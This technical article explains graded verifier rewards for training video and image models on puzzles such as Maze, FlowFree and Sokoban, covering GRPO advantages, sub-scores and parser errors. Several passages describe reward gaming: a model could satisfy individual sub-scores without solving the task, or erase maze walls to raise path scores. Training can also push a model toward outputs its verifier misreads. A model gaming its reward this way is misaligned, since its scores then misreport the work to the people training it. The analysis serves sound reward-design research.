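# Partial-credit rewards for structured generation: splitting task success into checkable properties

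## Background: how a generative model learns from a score

Suppose a video model receives a picture of a maze, with the start and goal marked, and an instruction to draw the route between them. In the video it generates, a line leaves the start and takes every turn correctly but stops three cells short of the goal, so a program that checks the result finds no complete path. If the training reward is 1 for a solved maze and 0 for everything else, this video gets 0, the same as a video of grey static.

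Partial-credit rewards can separate them. The designer of the training run breaks success into properties that a program can check one by one, such as whether the line forms an unbroken path and whether it stays out of the walls. Each property gets a score, and the scores are combined into a single number, so that the nearly finished route earns more than the static. The same method works for any output that has to obey rules and whose correctness can be divided into testable properties, such as a coloured puzzle board, an image that must contain exactly four cups, a database query, or a program with a set of tests. The main difficulty is that a model trained this way may get better at satisfying the individual properties without getting better at the whole task.

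### Policy, reward and verifier

A generative model draws each output at random from a probability distribution, so it can give different outputs for the same prompt. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trying things and receiving scores, such a model is called a *policy*. Training changes the policy's probabilities so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely.

The score a model learns from is called the *reward*. For rule-bound tasks, it can come from a *verifier*, a program that checks whether an output meets a rule, or grades how well it does, without a learned judge. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual version for language models, in which the reward is 1 if the output is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This is an *all-or-nothing reward*, which many papers call sparse or binary.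 A graded reward instead depends on *sub-properties*, checkable features that full success requires, or that the designer thinks it requires. The verifier gives each sub-property a *sub-score*, usually between 0 and 1. *Partial credit* is the reward an output gets for meeting some sub-properties without solving the task.

In supervised training, the more familiar way to teach a model a puzzle, the model adjusts its weights to reproduce example solutions. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that this teaches the model what a valid solution looks like without directly optimising the correctness of what it generates. Their supervised model drew paths and coloured in boards in the right style, but some of its paths were disconnected. To address this, their training recipe, VideoRLVR, adds a stage of reinforcement learning in which the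 model generates videos and a verifier scores them. The verifier can be ordinary code, such as a search through grid cells, because training uses only the score it returns and doesn't require calculating how that score would change with each pixel.

### The group and the advantage

A raw reward is hard to interpret alone. A score of 0.4 may be good on a hard maze and poor on an easy one. The older algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) therefore trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced PPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need the second network. GRPO samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each output's reward with the average for this *group*. VideoRLVR also uses GRPO.

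For a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of output $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In words, it is the distance of the output's reward above or below the group mean, in units of the group's standard deviation. Take four attempts at one maze, none of which solves it, with rewards invented for the example:

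| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right route, stops just short of the goal | 0.8 | +0.4 | +1.63 |
| Right route for the first half | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong corridor from the start | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.82 |
| Short line that runs through a wall | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.82 |

The mean is 0.4. The squared deviations average 0.06, so the standard deviation is about 0.245. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives the advantage in the last column. (Shao and colleagues write only "std", without specifying how to average the squared deviations. Dividing their sum by three instead of four would shrink every advantage by about 13 percent but not change the signs or the order.) Training now makes the first attempt more likely and the last two less likely, although all four failed.

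Under the all-or-nothing reward, the same four attempts all score 0, so the mean, the standard deviation and every numerator in the formula are also 0. Without adjustment, the formula would then be 0 divided by 0. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as *AgentMath* (2025) does, which makes all four advantages exactly zero. The advantages would also be zero if all four attempts had succeeded, or if all four had scored 0.4. The policy learns nothing from a group whose outputs all earn the same reward, even though these four videos took as much computing to generate as any others.

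The formula has two more consequences that matter for graded rewards. First, only the relative spacing of rewards within a group affects the advantages. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves them unchanged, because the mean and standard deviation also grow tenfold. Second, dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes a lot of weight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the biases of GRPO, since the standard deviation is small and the advantages are large when nearly all answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong. With an all-or-nothing reward and sixteen outputs, a single success gets an advantage of about 3.9, while eight successes get exactly 1 each.

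In the basic version of GRPO, every token of a text output receives that output's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative advantage, in proportion to the advantage. Two mechanisms limit how far the policy moves. *Clipping* stops pushing an action's probability once the ratio of its new to old probability has moved far enough in the desired direction, with limits commonly set at 0.8 and 1.2. The *KL penalty* discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues add this penalty to the training loss rather than the reward, so it doesn't affect the advantages. When all the advantages in a group are zero, only this penalty can still contribute to that group's update. AgentMath omits the penalty to encourage exploration.

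The DeepSeekMath experiments sampled 64 outputs per question and scored them with a learned reward model. The formula is the same when the scores come from a verifier instead.

### From text to video

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, which GRPO can raise or lower. The kind of video model that VideoRLVR trains instead starts with a compressed version of the whole video that is pure noise, and updates it in a fixed number of *denoising steps*. Each step uses the network's prediction to move that version a little closer to a clean one. After the last step, the model decodes the result into frames.

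In the standard procedure for flow-matching models, the family to which this video model belongs, these steps are deterministic. The starting noise settles everything that follows, so there is no probability attached to any single step, and the likelihood ratio that GRPO needs doesn't exist. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) solved this for flow-matching models by replacing the deterministic sampler with a random one that has the same distribution of noisy states at each noise level. Zhu and colleagues adopt that solution. In their version the next noisy state $x_{k+1}$ comes from a bell curve around the network's prediction:

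$$\pi_\theta(x_{k+1} \mid x_k, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(x_{k+1};\ \mu_\theta(x_k, c),\ \sigma_k^2 I\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the current noisy state, $c$ is the prompt (the first image and the instruction), $\mu_\theta$ is the state the network predicts, and $\sigma_k$ sets how much noise the step adds. Up to a constant, the log-probability of a step is minus the squared distance between the predicted state and the state reached, divided by $2\sigma_k^2$. The update therefore makes a video with a positive advantage more likely by moving the network's predictions towards the states that video passed through, and moves them away if the advantage is negative.

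### Maze, FlowFree and Sokoban

Zhu and colleagues train and test on three puzzles that a program can generate in any quantity and check by rule.

In **Maze**, the model must produce a connected path from the start to the goal that crosses no wall. The start and goal are in opposite corners, and the grids range from 7×7 to 21×21. A shortest-path search generates the example solution.

**FlowFree** is named after a phone game. The board shows pairs of coloured dots, and the player joins each pair with a path of its own colour. Paths may not cross or overlap, and together they must fill the board. The last condition makes the puzzle awkward because a path can connect its own pair but leave empty cells that no other colour can reach. Boards range from 5×5 to 8×8. The generator finds a single path that visits every cell, cuts it at random into one piece per colour, and erases everything except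 the ends of the pieces. This guarantees at least one solution, but there may be others, so the success test doesn't require a match with the stored solution. It checks that the original dots are still in place, the colours connect and the board is full.

Sokoban is a warehouse game from the early 1980s in which a player pushes boxes around a grid onto target cells. The player can push only one box at a time, and only if the cell beyond it is empty floor. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. The puzzles here have one to three boxes on grids from 6×6 to 10×10, with solutions of at most 60 moves. Sokoban's success test is the strictest of the three about how the model reaches the end. The boxes must finish on the targets, and every movement of player and box must be legal, so a video fails if a box slides through a wall, even if it lands on its target.

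Turning each of these rules into a sub-score is a separate problem. It is harder for video than for text because the scoring program first has to recover the board from pixels.

### The VideoRLVR set-up

The base model is Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, an openly available model with about five billion parameters that generates video from a text instruction and a first image. For each of the three puzzles, Zhu and colleagues generated 10,000 training instances and 1,000 test instances. They varied the colour themes so that the model could not rely on one look. Each training instance has an 81-frame solution video at 480×832 pixels, in which each move of the solution corresponds to one change of frame. The puzzle generator also stores facts that the verifier later uses, such as the grid layout and the positions of the endpoints.

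Training then runs in two stages. First, the model trains for five passes over the example videos. The resulting *supervised checkpoint* is both the starting policy for reinforcement learning and the reference model for the KL penalty, which has a weight of 0.04. The second stage is one pass over the same puzzles with GRPO, using groups of 16 videos per puzzle and 20 denoising steps per video. If every puzzle gets one group, this pass generates 480,000 videos, which is why the compute needed for sampling comes up so often in this work.

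The group size was a compromise between performance and generation time, which rises in proportion to group size. When Zhu and colleagues varied the size on Maze, performance improved as groups grew to 16, with diminishing returns beyond that. They attribute the weaker results from groups of four or fewer to noisy estimates of the mean and standard deviation. The four-video table above therefore illustrates the arithmetic, but a group that small would be a poor choice for training.

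The supervised stage is hard to skip. Before it, Wan2.2-TI2V-5B solved none of the test puzzles in any of the three tasks; after it, the model solved about two thirds of the mazes, though fewer than 3 percent of the FlowFree and Sokoban puzzles. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, ran a similar project with the same base model and a different set of mazes, and they tried applying GRPO to the base model directly. The results were poor. Their explanation is that the untrained model almost never reaches the region where a strict verifier has anything informative to report. Since their reward was already a graded one, partial credit evidently doesn't remove the need for a competent starting point. (The name Wan-R1 invites confusion. The comparison table of Zhu and colleagues also has an entry called Wan-R1, but that is another model, which had only supervised training.)

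### Two meanings of "dense"

Papers in this area describe rewards as dense or sparse in two senses. Liu and colleagues want a reward with "density", by which they mean that its values should carry information beyond success or failure. *Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) uses "sparse" to describe when the reward arrives. A model that scores images can't assess a half-denoised image well, so the reward arrives only at the end, for the clean image, and all the denoising steps have to share it. The title of *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) also uses the word in this second sense, in which even a finely graded reward is sparse if it arrives only at the end.

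DeepSeekMath gives an example of a reward that is dense in time. Besides scoring whole solutions, Shao and colleagues tried what they call process supervision, where a reward model scores every reasoning step. They normalised those scores across the whole group and set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. The sum therefore covers nearly every step for tokens near the beginning of a solution, but only the last step for tokens near the end.

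How finely a reward is graded doesn't depend on how often it is given. For example, a proof checker that marks each line right or wrong gives many rewards, but each is all-or-nothing. Here, *dense* means graded in value, and a *step-by-step reward* is one given at many points during generation.

VideoRLVR's reward is dense, but the verifier computes it only once, after the model has finished and decoded the video. In Sokoban, part of the reward is the fraction of legal transitions between frames. Those frames show successive moments in the puzzle, not successive denoising steps, since each denoising step works on the whole video at once. An illegal push halfway through the solution therefore lowers that video's single reward, and every denoising step that the update covers (in VideoRLVR, only the early ones) receives the same advantage.

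## Scoring connectivity, colour consistency and valid transitions

A verifier for images or video has a parser and a rule checker. The parser turns pixels into symbols, such as a grid of colour names or a list of player positions, and the rule checker computes the sub-scores from those symbols. To score a generated Sokoban video, for example, the verifier has to locate the boxes before it can decide whether a push was legal. The rule checker is often only a few lines of code. The parser is harder to get right, and its mistakes directly affect the reward.

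### From pixels to symbols

VideoRLVR's parser doesn't have to find a puzzle's cells, because another program drew the puzzle and the layout is stored. Most computer vision programs lack this advantage. Zhu and colleagues use a different method to read each puzzle.

For Maze, the scorer compares the first frame with the last and keeps the pixels that changed. The first frame shows the empty maze, so the changed pixels should be the path the model drew.

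For FlowFree, the parser takes the mean colour of each cell in the last frame. Averaging avoids penalising anti-aliasing, the blended pixels that soften the edges of shapes. In a pure blue cell 40 pixels wide with a 2-pixel white border, white covers 19 percent of the area, so the mean is a slightly paler blue that is still easy to recognise. But a cell that is half red and half blue has a purple mean, so if purple is also one of the board's colours, the parser may record a purple cell that the model never drew.

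To score Sokoban, the parser must use every frame, decoding the video into a sequence of moves (up, down, left, right). Two neighbouring frames should differ by at most one legal move.

Zhu and colleagues describe this parsing as part of their evaluation. They don't describe a separate parser for the training reward, although the reward needs the same information.

When the task is to follow one moving object, a tracker can replace the cell-by-cell reading. Liu and colleagues start a tracker on the player's position in the first frame and record its centre in every later frame. *Temporal Backtracking Search for Test-time Generative Video Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar procedure for mazes, used to find where a video went wrong and restart generation from there. Its verifier cuts the picture of the player out of the first frame and searches each later frame for the best match. It converts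 the matching position into a grid cell, then checks every move between cells against the stored maze. The verifier counts it as a failure if the player crosses a wall, if it loses track of the player, or if a second player appears, which is an error video models can easily make.

Still images of free-standing objects have no grid to look up. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, ask image models for arrangements of coloured shapes, such as three red circles to the left of two blue squares. The model may put the shapes anywhere that satisfies the request. Their system, Verifiable Visual Rewards (VVR), finds the shapes in four steps, with no learned detector:

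1. It estimates the background from the median colour along the edge of the image and discards pixels that resemble it.
2. It sorts the remaining pixels into eight colours by fixed ranges of hue, making a separate mask for each colour. It then removes isolated specks from each mask and fills small holes.
3. It groups touching pixels of a mask into regions. Each region is a candidate object.
4. It measures each region's outline and scores it as a circle, a square and a triangle, using properties such as the ratio of width to height. It then matches the regions to the requested objects by colour and shape.

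### VideoRLVR's sub-scores

Zhu and colleagues describe each sub-score in a phrase and give no formula, so there are several ways to compute each one. The scoring rules and numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

**Maze** has one sub-score for the connectivity of the path from start to goal and another that penalises wall violations. A simple connectivity score would follow the drawn line from the start and return the fraction of the route it completes. A line that stops three cells short on a 20-cell route would score 17/20, or 0.85. The wall score could be 1 minus the share of drawn pixels that lie on walls. A straight line from start to goal would then have perfect connectivity but a poor wall score.

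Connectivity could also be a yes-or-no test, which would give both the nearly finished route and the video of static a score of 0. Zhu and colleagues introduce their sub-scores as measures of partial progress, which suggests a graded score, but their wording for Maze fits either version.

**FlowFree** has four checkable properties: whether each colour's path runs validly from one endpoint to the other, whether the original dots are still in place, whether each colour forms a connected region, and how much of the grid the colours cover. A region is connected only if its cells join along edges; touching at a corner doesn't count.

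Here is a 4×4 board with four colours, one size smaller than any in the VideoRLVR data. Capital letters are the original dots, lowercase letters are cells that the solver or the model filled in, and full stops are empty cells.

```
Puzzle        One solution    Model's last frame
R . . .       R r r r         R r r r
. . B R       b b B R         b . B R
B G . .       B G g g         B G g g
Y . Y G       Y y Y G         Y y Y y
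```

The model made two mistakes. It left a gap in the blue path, and it ran yellow over the green dot in the bottom right corner.

| Sub-property | Illustrative rule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Path validity | Share of colours whose two dots are joined (red, yellow) | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Endpoint preservation | Share of dots that keep their colour | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| Connected regions | Share of colours whose cells form one piece (red, green, yellow) | 3/4 = 0.75 |
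| Coverage | Share of cells filled with one of the board's colours | 15/16 = 0.94 |

The all-or-nothing reward for this board is 0. The four sub-scores differ because they penalize different mistakes. Green counts as connected, since its three remaining cells touch, but it isn't a valid path because one of its ends is gone.

Small differences in the scoring rules change these numbers a lot. Zhu and colleagues define coverage as grid coverage "by valid path colors". If that means any colour that belongs on the board, the score is 0.94. If it means only colours whose path is valid, just the five red and four yellow cells count, and coverage drops to 0.56. The untouched puzzle also earns partial credit. All eight dots are in place, so endpoint preservation is 1, and coverage is 0.5 on the looser reading. Path validity and connected regions are both 0, so in this example only those two sub-scores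 clearly separate an attempt from a blank board.

**Sokoban** has two sub-scores. The first is the fraction of boxes that end on target cells. The second is the fraction of transitions between frames that obey the movement rules. The checker uses the stored puzzle data to look for illegal pulls and for players or boxes that jump across the board.

That fraction depends on what counts as a transition. Suppose the solution takes 20 moves and a box slides through a wall in one of them. If the checker counts only frames in which something moves, the score is 19/20, or 0.95. But an 81-frame video has 80 changes of frame, and if the checker counts the motionless ones as valid, the score is 79/80, or about 0.99. A video in which nothing moves would then get a perfect process score.

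### Wan-R1: comparing a path with the stored solution

Liu and colleagues give formulas taken from VR-Bench, a maze benchmark with five types of puzzle from *Reasoning via Video* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The first two sub-scores compare the tracked path with the shortest path, which a solver finds for each puzzle.

Call the steps of the stored path $v_1, \dots, v_n$ and the steps of the generated path $\hat{v}_1, \dots, \hat{v}_n$. The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. *Exact match* multiplies the results for all the steps:

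$$R_{\text{EM}} = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(\hat{v}_j = v_j)$$

One wrong step makes the product 0, so this is an all-or-nothing score. *Precision* gives partial credit:

$$R_{\text{PR}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \prod_{k=1}^{j} \mathbb{I}(\hat{v}_k = v_k)$$

The inner product is 1 if every step up to $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Precision is therefore the number of consecutive correct steps from the start, divided by the length of the path.

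Take a ten-step path with an error at step four. The inner product is 1 for steps one to three and 0 for the other seven, so precision is 3/10, or 0.3, and exact match is 0. Precision stays at 0.3 even if steps five to ten all agree with the stored path. If the only error comes at step ten, precision is 0.9, and if it comes at step one, precision is 0. (The "precision" that Zhu and colleagues report for their mazes is something else, the share of drawn pixels that belong to the reference path.)

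The third sub-score, *fidelity*, measures whether the maze itself stays the same. The checker compares the background of each of $M$ sampled frames with that of the first frame. For the $m$-th sampled frame, it counts the pixels that have changed by more than a set threshold, $c_m$, and divides by the number of pixels it can compare, $N_m$. Fidelity is 1 minus the average of these fractions:

$$R_{\text{MF}} = 1 - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{c_m}{N_m}$$

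Liu and colleagues added this term because a model could otherwise earn high path scores while altering the maze in later frames, for example by removing walls.

Fidelity drops only slightly when a small but important part of the background changes. If a wall segment takes up 1,000 of 200,000 background pixels and disappears halfway through the video, fidelity falls from 1 to 0.9975. Large changes lower it noticeably. After reinforcement learning, average fidelity fell from 94.1 to 73.0 percent on Sokoban, even though fidelity was part of the reward, while it rose from 91.2 to 94.1 percent on regular mazes. Liu and colleagues don't explain the Sokoban drop but say it needs further investigation.

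The second task, robot navigation through real scenes, has no cells or walls to extract, so its score comes from comparing the generated video with a recording of a real robot. A pretrained image encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, and the sub-scores measure how similar the frames are on average, whether the scene changes at a similar pace, and how well the first and last frames agree. The score is still graded and automatic, but it doesn't check whether the video follows a rule. A high value means only that the video resembles the recording in the features the encoder represents.

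### VVR: a verdict and a graded score together

In VVR, every requirement in the prompt has its own verifier, which returns a pass or fail and a partial-credit score between 0 and 1. Both come from the same measurement.

Take the requirement that the red circles be to the left of the blue squares. The verifier computes the mean horizontal position of each group's centres and subtracts the red mean from the blue one. Call the difference $\delta$ and the required margin $m$. The verdict is a pass if $\delta \geq m$, and the partial-credit score is

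$$q = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{\delta}{m}\right)\right)$$

The score is the achieved separation divided by the required margin, limited to the range 0 to 1. With a margin of 24 pixels, a separation of 18 fails with a score of 0.75, and a separation of 24 passes with a score of 1. If the circles are to the right of the squares, the score is 0 at any distance, so moving them closer doesn't raise the score until they cross to the left.

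Because the verifier compares mean positions, it can pass images that a strict reader would reject. For example, an image with circles at horizontal positions 50, 60 and 310 and squares at 200 and 300 passes because the means, 140 and 250, are 110 apart, even though one circle is to the right of both squares. VVR has a separate requirement, "all left of", for prompts that ask for every object to be on one side.

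Counting works similarly. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the absolute error to the target number, with a minimum of 0. If the prompt asks for four circles, drawing three or five scores 0.75, and drawing eight scores 0. A fifth circle also lowers a separate sub-score that penalises objects that match nothing in the prompt.

A placement can pass without getting a full score. For "between", the score falls as the object moves away from the line joining its two neighbours, and a score of 0.70 or more passes. With neighbours 200 pixels apart, an object in the middle third can be up to 15 pixels off the line and still pass. The policy is therefore still rewarded for improving after it has met the requirement, whereas for "left of" the reward is flat beyond the margin.

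VVR counts an image as correct in testing only if every requirement passes, but in training it combines the graded scores into one reward using weights and penalty factors.

### One stored solution, or any valid one

Some of these sub-scores require a stored solution for comparison, while others need only the rules and the starting position. They also differ in whether they depend on the final state or on the process that led to it.

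| Sub-score | Compared with | Computed from |
|---|---|---|
| VideoRLVR: path connectivity, walls | Maze layout | Drawn path |
| VideoRLVR: the four FlowFree scores | Original dots and puzzle rules | Last frame |
| VideoRLVR: boxes on targets | Target cells | Last frame |
| VideoRLVR: valid transitions | Movement rules | All frames |
| Wan-R1: exact match, precision | Stored shortest path | Tracked path |
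| Wan-R1: fidelity | First frame | Sampled frames |
| VVR: all requirements | The prompt | The image |

Checking an answer against a stored solution requires no knowledge of the rules, but a puzzle may have other solutions. In *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026) find problems with both of the usual comparisons in planning puzzles: exact match rejects valid alternatives, and step-by-step accuracy rewards overlap with the stored moves even when the solution fails. A ten-move Sokoban solution with one wrong move would have a step-by-step accuracy of 0.9, although the wrong move may have trapped a box in a corner. They use a solver to check whether each answer works, and report workable and optimal solutions separately.

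Whether comparing an output with the stored solution gives the same result as checking it against the rules depends on the puzzle. VideoRLVR's mazes come from standard maze-carving algorithms, which in their usual form leave exactly one route between any two cells, apart from detours into dead ends, so the two methods should usually give the same result. In FlowFree, the results differed. The supervised checkpoint reached an overlap score (F1, which balances missing cells against wrong ones) of 42.4 with the stored solutions but solved only 2.4 percent of the boards. Google's Veo 3.1 had an overlap score of 7.5 and solved 4.0 percent. The difference in solved boards is too small to rank the two models, but the supervised model was far ahead on overlap.

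Trapfield, one of the VR-Bench puzzles, raises the same problem for Wan-R1. The player crosses a field while avoiding trap squares, so there can be several shortest routes. The supervised model that Wan and colleagues trained reached the goal every time, and its paths were on average only about 4 percent longer than the shortest one, but it matched the stored path in only 38.9 percent of cases. Many of the paths that didn't match may have been different routes of the same length. When Liu and colleagues trained this model further with a reward for matching the stored path, exact match rose to 90.3 percent while the success rate stayed at 100 percent. Some of that gain may come from learning which of several equally good routes the solver tends to return.

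### The final state and the process

A video can pass a check of its final state even if it broke the rules along the way. VR-Bench's *success rate* measures only whether the player ends in the goal region. OpenAI's Sora 2 reached the goal in 75.0 percent of the regular mazes but followed the shortest path exactly in only 1.4 percent. When it succeeded, its tracked path was on average about four times as long as necessary. Across the models they tested, Wan and colleagues saw balls break through walls, or vanish and reappear elsewhere. They used a vision-language model to score such violations separately.

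In *ViDecide*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe how a video from Seedance 2.5, a commercial model, reached a puzzle's target arrangement through physically impossible moves. Their tests include VideoRLVR's three games, and they count a video as successful only if it reaches the goal and every transition is valid.

Whether the process needs checking depends on what the answer is. A FlowFree solution is the finished board, so the order in which the colours appeared doesn't matter. In Sokoban the answer is the sequence of pushes, and the last frame alone can't show whether the boxes got there legally. VideoRLVR's sub-scores follow this division, with a process score only for Sokoban. The process score is harder to compute reliably because the parser has to read every frame correctly instead of one.

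### When the parser is wrong

Li and colleagues show that a small colour problem can lead the verifier to misidentify a shape. In one image, a requested purple circle shaded into pink. The purple mask covered only the upper part, which scored highest as a triangle, at 0.62. The verifier therefore detected a purple triangle where a person would see a badly coloured circle. In another image, a green circle with a tail scored 0.69 as a circle, while undistorted circles in the same picture scored between 0.89 and 0.99. Blur did less harm, and a blurred purple square still scored 1.00 as a square.

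An object lost in this way can affect several sub-scores, because the count and the spatial relations use the same list of objects. To limit such errors, VVR measures an object's extent from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its pixel positions, so that a few stray pixels don't inflate the measurement. When two objects touch and merge into one region, VVR counts the region as two if its area is about double that of a single object.

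In video, how much a tracking error lowers the score also depends on the scoring rule. If a model solves a ten-step maze perfectly but the tracker misreads step four, Wan-R1's precision drops from 1 to 0.3 and exact match from 1 to 0, as if the model had made the mistake. Scoring the fraction of valid transitions gives a smaller penalty. One misread frame usually invalidates two transitions, the one into it and the one out of it, so a perfect 20-move Sokoban video with one misread frame would score 0.9.

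The group comparison in GRPO can magnify a small scoring error. Suppose the parser misreads one of 16 perfect videos of the same puzzle and scores it 0.95, while the other 15 score 1. Because only the relative spacing of the rewards matters, the misread video receives an advantage of about −3.9, the same as if it had scored 0. Training then pushes the policy away from a correct solution. Random errors add noise that partly cancels out across groups. Errors that favour a particular kind of output are worse, because the policy can learn to produce more of it.

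*MindTopo* (2026), which tests models on topological puzzles, provides evidence about the direction of such errors. Its verifier samples 41 evenly spaced frames from each video and checks whether neighbouring samples form a valid transition, so it can miss a violation that begins and ends between two samples. The verifier also decides whether the last frame is readable enough to score. In an audit against a human reviewer, 38 of the 40 errors came from accepting a final state that the reviewer considered unscorable. *MindTopo* uses the verifier only for diagnosis and describes it as good enough for that. If used as a training reward, it would sometimes give credit for frames that a person couldn't interpret.

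### How accurate is a verifier?

A verifier for generated puzzles can be perfect on clean drawings and still fail on images that models generate. For each of their 10,720 test tasks, Li and colleagues checked that the verifier accepted a correct rendered image, then rejected the same image after they changed one requirement. The verifier passed every check, but the images came from a drawing program and lacked the shading, tails and blur of generated pictures.

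They therefore also tested it on generated images. During development they collected 3,947 human decisions to set the boundaries of perceptual categories, such as where red ends and pink begins. They then ran two audits in which each image tested one requirement and one annotator labelled it without seeing the verifier's answer. Cohen's kappa, in the last column, measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement.

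| Audit | Agreement with decisive human labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier audit, 528 images | 421 of 452 (93.1%) | 0.86 |
| Larger audit, 512 images, version frozen beforehand | 454 of 508 (89.4%) | 0.78 |
| Same 512 images, after calibration that used them | 481 of 508 (94.7%) | 0.89 |

The released verifier, which produced all the scores in the paper, had 94.7 percent agreement. But Li and colleagues had used the same labels to calibrate it, so this figure probably overstates its accuracy. The 89.4 percent figure is a fairer measure of performance on new images, though it belongs to an earlier version. The released version's true accuracy may lie between the two, and a third audit on new images would settle whether it does. One strength of the larger audit is that it included images from models trained with earlier VVR rewards, since training may push a model towards the kinds of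 image that its verifier misreads.

These percentages are for single requirements, and a prompt usually has several. If each reading were right 94.7 percent of the time and errors were independent, all ten readings for a prompt with ten requirements would be right 58 percent of the time. This calculation is rough because errors often occur together, as with the purple circle, and because an image that fails several requirements will get the correct overall verdict even if the verifier misjudges one of them. But a graded reward uses every reading, so an error can change the reward even when it doesn't change the verdict.

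Zhu and colleagues report no comparable audit for VideoRLVR. Their parser may well be more accurate than VVR's, because a known grid and known starting positions make the boards easier to read. But their success rates on FlowFree and Sokoban are low enough for a small number of misread boards to matter. If a parser wrongly accepted 1 percent of failed boards, a model that solved none of 1,000 test puzzles would appear to have solved ten. That would be a success rate of 1 percent, about two-fifths of the 2.4 percent that the supervised checkpoint achieved on FlowFree.

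## Combining the sub-scores into one reward

GRPO needs one number per output, so the designer has to combine the sub-scores. Suppose two maze videos both fail. One reaches the goal by cutting through a wall, and the other stays in the corridors but stops before the goal. Training will usually make one more likely than the other, and the rule for combining the sub-scores determines which.

### Four rules applied to one group

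Say the verifier gives each maze video a connectivity score $c$ and a wall score $w$, where $w = 1$ means that the path touches no wall. There are several ways to combine them:

- A **weighted sum** adds the scores, here as $0.5c + 0.5w$.
- A **product** multiplies them: $c \cdot w$.
- A **minimum** takes the lower of the two.
- A **gate** counts a later sub-score only if an earlier one passes. Here the reward is $0.5c$, plus $0.5w$ if $c$ is at least 0.8.

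The table applies each rule to the same four invented attempts, with the advantages in brackets.

| Attempt | $c$ | $w$ | Sum | Product | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean route, stops short of the goal | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.90 (+1.52) | 0.80 (+1.45) | 0.80 (+1.18) | 0.90 (+1.22) |
| Reaches the goal, partly through walls | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 (+0.17) | 0.40 (+0.04) | 0.40 (−0.17) | 0.70 (+0.64) |
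| Gets part of the way, clips some walls | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 (−0.51) | 0.36 (−0.11) | 0.60 (+0.51) | 0.30 (−0.50) |
| Draws nothing | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 (−1.18) | 0 (−1.38) | 0 (−1.52) | 0 (−1.36) |

All four rules rank the clean route first and the blank video last, but they order the middle two differently. The minimum makes the half-finished path more likely and the path through the walls less likely. The other rules do the opposite, although the product barely changes either probability.

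Under the sum, raising $w$ by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the reward whatever $c$ is. The policy gets a signal from any improvement, but a high score on one property can offset a low score on another. The second attempt makes up for its wall violations by reaching the goal. The blank video gets half the maximum reward because it draws nothing and so has no wall violations.

If the reward is the product of the two sub-scores, an improvement in $c$ raises it by only $w$ times that improvement. When $w$ is 0, a line that gets 90 percent of the way to the goal and one that gets 20 percent of the way both earn 0. If both sub-scores are yes-or-no tests, their product is the same as the all-or-nothing reward.

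Taking the minimum of the sub-scores also prevents a high score on one property from making up for a low score on another, but it rewards improvement only in the lowest-scoring property. None of the systems in the previous section uses it.

When one sub-score gates another, their order matters. If connectivity counted only when the wall score was at least 0.8, the blank video would earn 0.5 and rank second. The first condition should therefore be something the model can't satisfy by doing nothing.

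### Does a product separate outputs more sharply?

VideoRLVR multiplies the two sub-scores for Maze. Zhu and colleagues argue that this gives "sharper reward separation" within a group than adding them would, because only a path that does well on both properties scores highly. They don't report a run with a sum, but we can work out the difference with algebra.

The raw rewards in the table do spread out more under the product, with a standard deviation of 0.28 against 0.15 for the sum. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so this difference in scale disappears. The best attempt even gets a slightly smaller advantage under the product. What remains after normalisation is clearer if the product is written as

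$$c\,w = (c + w) - 1 + (1 - c)(1 - w)$$

Subtracting the group mean removes the $-1$, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant factor. The product and the equal-weight sum can therefore give different advantages only because of the last term, which multiplies the two shortfalls. That term is zero whenever either sub-score is perfect. In the table, only the third attempt falls short on both. If that attempt were left out of the group, the two rules would give the other three the same advantages.

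The rules differ most when a group contains everything from complete success to complete failure. Suppose four outputs have scores (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The sum gives them advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, while the product gives +1.73 to the solved maze and −0.58 to each of the others. Here the product separates success from half-success more sharply than the sum does, but it doesn't distinguish half-success from complete failure.

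This tradeoff may be good for Maze, where the supervised checkpoint already solved about two thirds of the puzzles and most groups of 16 should contain a success. It would be worse for FlowFree and Sokoban, where the checkpoint solved under 3 percent. VideoRLVR uses sums for those two tasks.

### What the published weights reward

VideoRLVR's FlowFree reward weights path validity at 0.15, endpoint preservation at 0.35, connected regions at 0.30 and grid coverage at 0.20. Under the illustrative scoring rules from the previous section, and if any of the board's colours counts as coverage, the flawed 4×4 board scores 0.79 and the untouched puzzle scores 0.45.

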